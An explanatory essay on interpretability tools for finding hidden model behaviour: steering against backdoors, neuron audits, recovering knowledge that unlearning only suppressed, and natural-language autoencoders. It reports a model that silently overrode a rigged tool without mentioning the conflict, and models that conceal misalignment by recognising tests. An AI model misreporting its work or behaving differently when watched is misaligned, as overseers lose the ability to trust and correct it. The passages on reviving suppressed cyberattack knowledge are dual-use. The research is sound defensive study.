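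A backdoor can look like one feature for the same reason that refusal can. If an early layer detects the full combination of trigger conditions and writes the result along a single direction, steering along that direction skips the detection step.

In practice, that direction is hard to find without the trigger. In *Ghost Hunt*, Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to switch off the backdoors in 16 models with up to 8 billion parameters. They built one steering direction from six general questions that Anthropic had used in earlier work on probes for backdoored models. This direction worked no better than random ones. A direction built from the trigger worked better, but a user who suspects a backdoor wouldn't normally know the trigger.

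This fits the idea that untriggered text lacks the relevant signal, so a contrast between such texts can't contain it. The general questions may also have been a poor choice, or the push may have been too broad to undo only one behaviour. No single push switched off the backdoor across a whole model family without breaking the models. Harabor and colleagues warn that multiple-choice tests can miss the damage steering does to written answers.

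### Finding hidden behaviour with neurons

Anthropic research found individual neurons easier to interpret than expected. In its second part, on safety, Shone and Dunlap selected neurons by reading what activates them and what they add to the residual stream, without training a dictionary or collecting labelled examples. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search but usually worse than classifiers trained on examples. As steering vectors, they worked about as well as trained methods.

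Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron as a steering vector with a context-dependent gate. Steering with the vector bypasses the gate, so it provides little evidence about how features combine to activate the neuron. Steering with the refusal direction has a similar limitation.

Shone and Dunlap found the neurons most useful for comparing a fine-tuned model with its original. They conclude that fine-tuning reuses functions the model learned in pre-training. If so, a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning in both versions, and comparing them yields a readable list of what has become stronger or weaker. They applied this comparison to models with backdoors, emergent misalignment and subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from seemingly unrelated data.

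They also ran a blind audit, and the Chinese technology outlet 新智元's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026) gives its results. The audit covered 68 fine-tuned models, of which 58 had a hidden behaviour and 10 were clean controls. Some models believed planted falsehoods or exploited flaws in their reward, and others gave hints about a secret word while refusing to say it. Claude Opus 5.5 acted as the auditor without knowing what any of the models had learned. It examined each of the 58 three times with each of three sets of tools:

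| What the auditor could use | Correct audits, out of 174 |
|---|---|
| The model's outputs | 40% |
| Outputs, plus steering along the main changes from fine-tuning | 61% |
| Both of these, plus readings from neurons | 75% |

Neuron readings therefore added 14 percentage points to an auditor that could already steer. They were decisive for the model that talks about Israeli food. None of the audit's prompts mentioned 2027, which triggers the behaviour, so it never appeared in the outputs, but the auditor with neuron readings identified it all three times. The percentages cover only models that had a behaviour to find, so they don't measure false alarms. Opus 5.5 also graded the audits, although it could check them against a description of each model's training.

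An auditor may need only a few altered neurons to guess what a model was trained to do, but explaining the hidden behaviour completely is harder. The 75% measures how often the guesses were right, not the share of any behaviour that the neurons account for.

### Knowledge hidden behind a condition

Unlearning is training meant to make a model forget something, such as how to carry out cyberattacks. Shone and Dunlap tested 23 publicly released unlearned models on a benchmark of 1,987 multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity. Some scored close to 25%, about what guessing would give.

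新智元 reports that the researchers also compared the probabilities each model gave to the full text of the possible answers, instead of having it choose a letter. By this measure, 14 of the 23 models still ranked the correct answer first on most of the questions that the original model had got right. The knowledge seemed to be present but disconnected from the choice of letter. Part of this result could come from the wording, since a correct answer may sound more plausible than the alternatives. Testing a model that had never learned the subject would show how large that effect is.

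In several of the models, which each have about 460,000 neurons, returning a few dozen neurons to their earlier state was enough to make some suppressed answers rank first again. This supports the view that the knowledge survived.

Shone and Dunlap found two ways that unlearning hid the knowledge. Some methods suppressed an answer near the output, after the middle layers had apparently computed it. Others acted like a backdoor triggered by the subject, so that text about cybersecurity disrupted the model's computation. The methods that looked most successful on the standard test were the backdoor-like ones.

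In such a model, the knowledge and the disruption interact, because the knowledge has little effect on the answer while the disruption is active. But the disruption can be a single direction in the model's activity. In models from two unlearning methods, questions about cybersecurity shifted the activity in a consistent direction. When the researchers removed only that shift, the share of questions where the correct answer ranked first rose from 32–47% to 72–84%.

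The result resembles the study of withheld answers in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where suppressing one feature restored most of the model's accuracy. In both cases, one quantity controls whether the model uses the information it has stored, but the content of its answer depends on much more. With an explanation that covered only the controlling direction, we could predict when the model fails but not what answers it gives otherwise.

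### Describing activity in words

All the methods so far describe a model's activity with a fixed list of directions, features or neurons. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) uses ordinary text instead. Its natural language autoencoder (NLA) has two parts, both adapted from the model under study. A verbaliser takes an activation vector and writes a description of it, usually a few short paragraphs. A reconstructor then estimates the vector from that description alone.

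The two parts first train on another model's summaries of text, after which they explain about 30–40% of the variance in the activations. They then train together, the reconstructor by ordinary regression and the verbaliser by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for lower reconstruction error. The finished NLAs explained 60–80% of the variance.

That reward does not require the descriptions to be true or even readable, so the two parts could in principle have learned to use a private code. To test for this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French. Reconstruction became only slightly worse, which suggests that most of the information is in the words' ordinary meaning.

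The descriptions contain many false details. For example, the description of a text about Korean historical records might include a particular source that the text never mentions. Claims were more reliable when they concerned general themes rather than specifics, and when they recurred over several neighbouring tokens. The researchers therefore used NLAs to suggest hypotheses, which they checked by other means.

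#### The audit of Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic used NLAs when it audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case, the NLA descriptions suggested that the model persistently represented the user as a native Russian speaker well before it wrote any Russian. This led the researchers to suspect faulty training data, and they found examples with prompts translated into English but responses left in the original language.

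In another case, the researchers rigged a calculation tool to return 492 when the correct answer was 491. Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had already worked out the answer and relied on that instead of the tool. An attribution graph supported this, with a feature for "ends in 91" outcompeting one for "ends in 92". References to deception appeared only as the model wrote its answer, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that it had noticed the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive.

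Using NLAs, the researchers also found signs that Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested when its written reasoning never mentioned this. Such a suspicion can't be checked directly, so they varied how likely it should be, for example by making artificial scenarios more realistic, and the NLA measure changed as expected. The measure flagged 2 of 50 transcripts from ordinary coding work, both conversations about designing evaluations.

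Editing the descriptions gave some causal evidence. In a toy experiment, Opus 4.6's instructions rewarded even numbers while the user asked for an odd one, and the model nearly always gave an even number. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description, reconstructed both versions, and steered the model with the difference between the two reconstructions. This produced odd numbers much more often than steering with a random vector did.

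The strongest test of NLAs was a benchmark based on a model with a planted hidden objective. Auditing agents with NLAs found the root cause of the model's misalignment more effectively than agents with other tools. They could succeed without seeing the data that had produced the objective, which earlier auditing agents needed. According to the newsletter *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights March 25*, when people audited a model with hidden goals in 2025, the most effective techniques were searching the training data and analysing SAE features. A team with only ordinary access to the model failed.

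#### What a description in words implies about additivity

A sentence can describe a pair of features, or a relation between five things, where an SAE might need an extra dictionary entry. The reconstructor is also a nonlinear network, so its vector for "a dangerous request inside a story" need not be the sum of its vectors for danger and for stories.

NLAs can therefore describe interactions that an SAE would miss, but their success is not evidence that such interactions are important, because a nonlinear network can also learn to add up separate features. NLAs explain 60–80% of the variance, which is similar to the figures for many SAEs, and the studies used different models and layers, so the comparison does not support either view.

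Researchers could use NLAs to look for interactions directly. They could write four versions of a description, with both of two properties, with each one alone and with neither, and reconstruct a vector R from each. The interaction would be

R(both) − R(first only) − R(second only) + R(neither)

If this were close to zero for most pairs of properties, the reconstructor would be adding them together. The test would cover only one layer's activity, so researchers would also have to steer the model with the four vectors and measure its behaviour.

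### Are planted defects simpler than natural ones?

Much of this evidence comes from faults that researchers created on purpose, which are probably unusually simple. Fine-tuning is short and usually has one theme. It can leave a trace of that theme in the model's activations even on unrelated text, which makes the theme easier to identify. The same newsletter points out that the 2025 audit used synthetic documents to plant the objective, and that ordinary training may spread a behaviour's causes over many more sources.

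The form of the training can limit complexity as well. The 68 models in the blind audit were LoRA adapters, which leave the original weights alone and add a small correction to some of them. For an input x, a correction of rank r has the form

(v₁ · x)u₁ + (v₂ · x)u₂ + … + (vᵣ · x)uᵣ

For any input, this correction outputs a mixture of r fixed directions. With rank one, the output is a single direction scaled by a single number. Finding a few directions behind such a model's behaviour is therefore less surprising than finding them in a model whose weights were all free to change, although later layers can turn even a rank-one correction into something more complicated.

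However, planted faults seem to be built from components that formed in ordinary training. The persona features behind emergent misalignment apparently come from pre-training, as do the neurons that fine-tuning reuses. Emergent misalignment is also only partly planted, because researchers choose the narrow training data but don't specify the broad misbehaviour that follows. The language switching in Opus 4.6 arose by accident in real training, and researchers could still state its cause in a sentence.

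That last case is subject to selection bias, because a fault with no simple cause is much less likely to be published as a success. Audits of planted faults avoid this bias, since researchers fix the list of models in advance and count the failures. Even with neurons, a quarter of the blind audits failed. A good next step would be to plant faults of increasing complexity, from a single persona to a condition on five separate features, and measure how quickly the success rate falls.

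### How laboratories have responded

Google DeepMind's interpretability team had already given basic SAE research a lower priority. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues describe the team's broader move from ambitious reverse-engineering to work that directly addresses problems in making advanced AI safe. They want researchers to measure progress on concrete tasks, such as finding the hidden goal of a model organism or stopping emergent misalignment without changing the training data.

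One of their examples is an audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose rate of misalignment on Anthropic's existing tests had dropped to 0% because the model had become much better at recognising them. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction for evaluation awareness, the rate rose to about 8%. Nanda and colleagues say this only partly solved the problem, so the rate without any awareness could be higher.

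Subtracting one direction made the tests useful again, without requiring a full account of the model. But the same result also shows why it is risky to explain misbehaviour with a single feature. The tendency to misbehave had no visible effect while the model recognised the test, so a monitor calibrated only on those tests would have missed it.

Anthropic's team had long aimed to decompose models into interpretable components and describe how they interact, but it announced a similar change in December 2026. Lindsey writes that a complete account has proved difficult and that the team now favours work likely to help with safety within about 18 months. One reason is that Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve much more without writing out its reasoning than earlier Claude models could. Another is the need to investigate real incidents, which often means finding out what the model represented when it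 acted.

Neither team's decision is direct evidence that safety-relevant behaviours depend on high-order interactions. Even if refusal took only a few features, a complete account of everything a model does could be out of reach simply because there is so much to describe. The change does suggest that the tools that work best in practice don't depend on settling the question. Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools that translate activity into text, although Lindsey doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.
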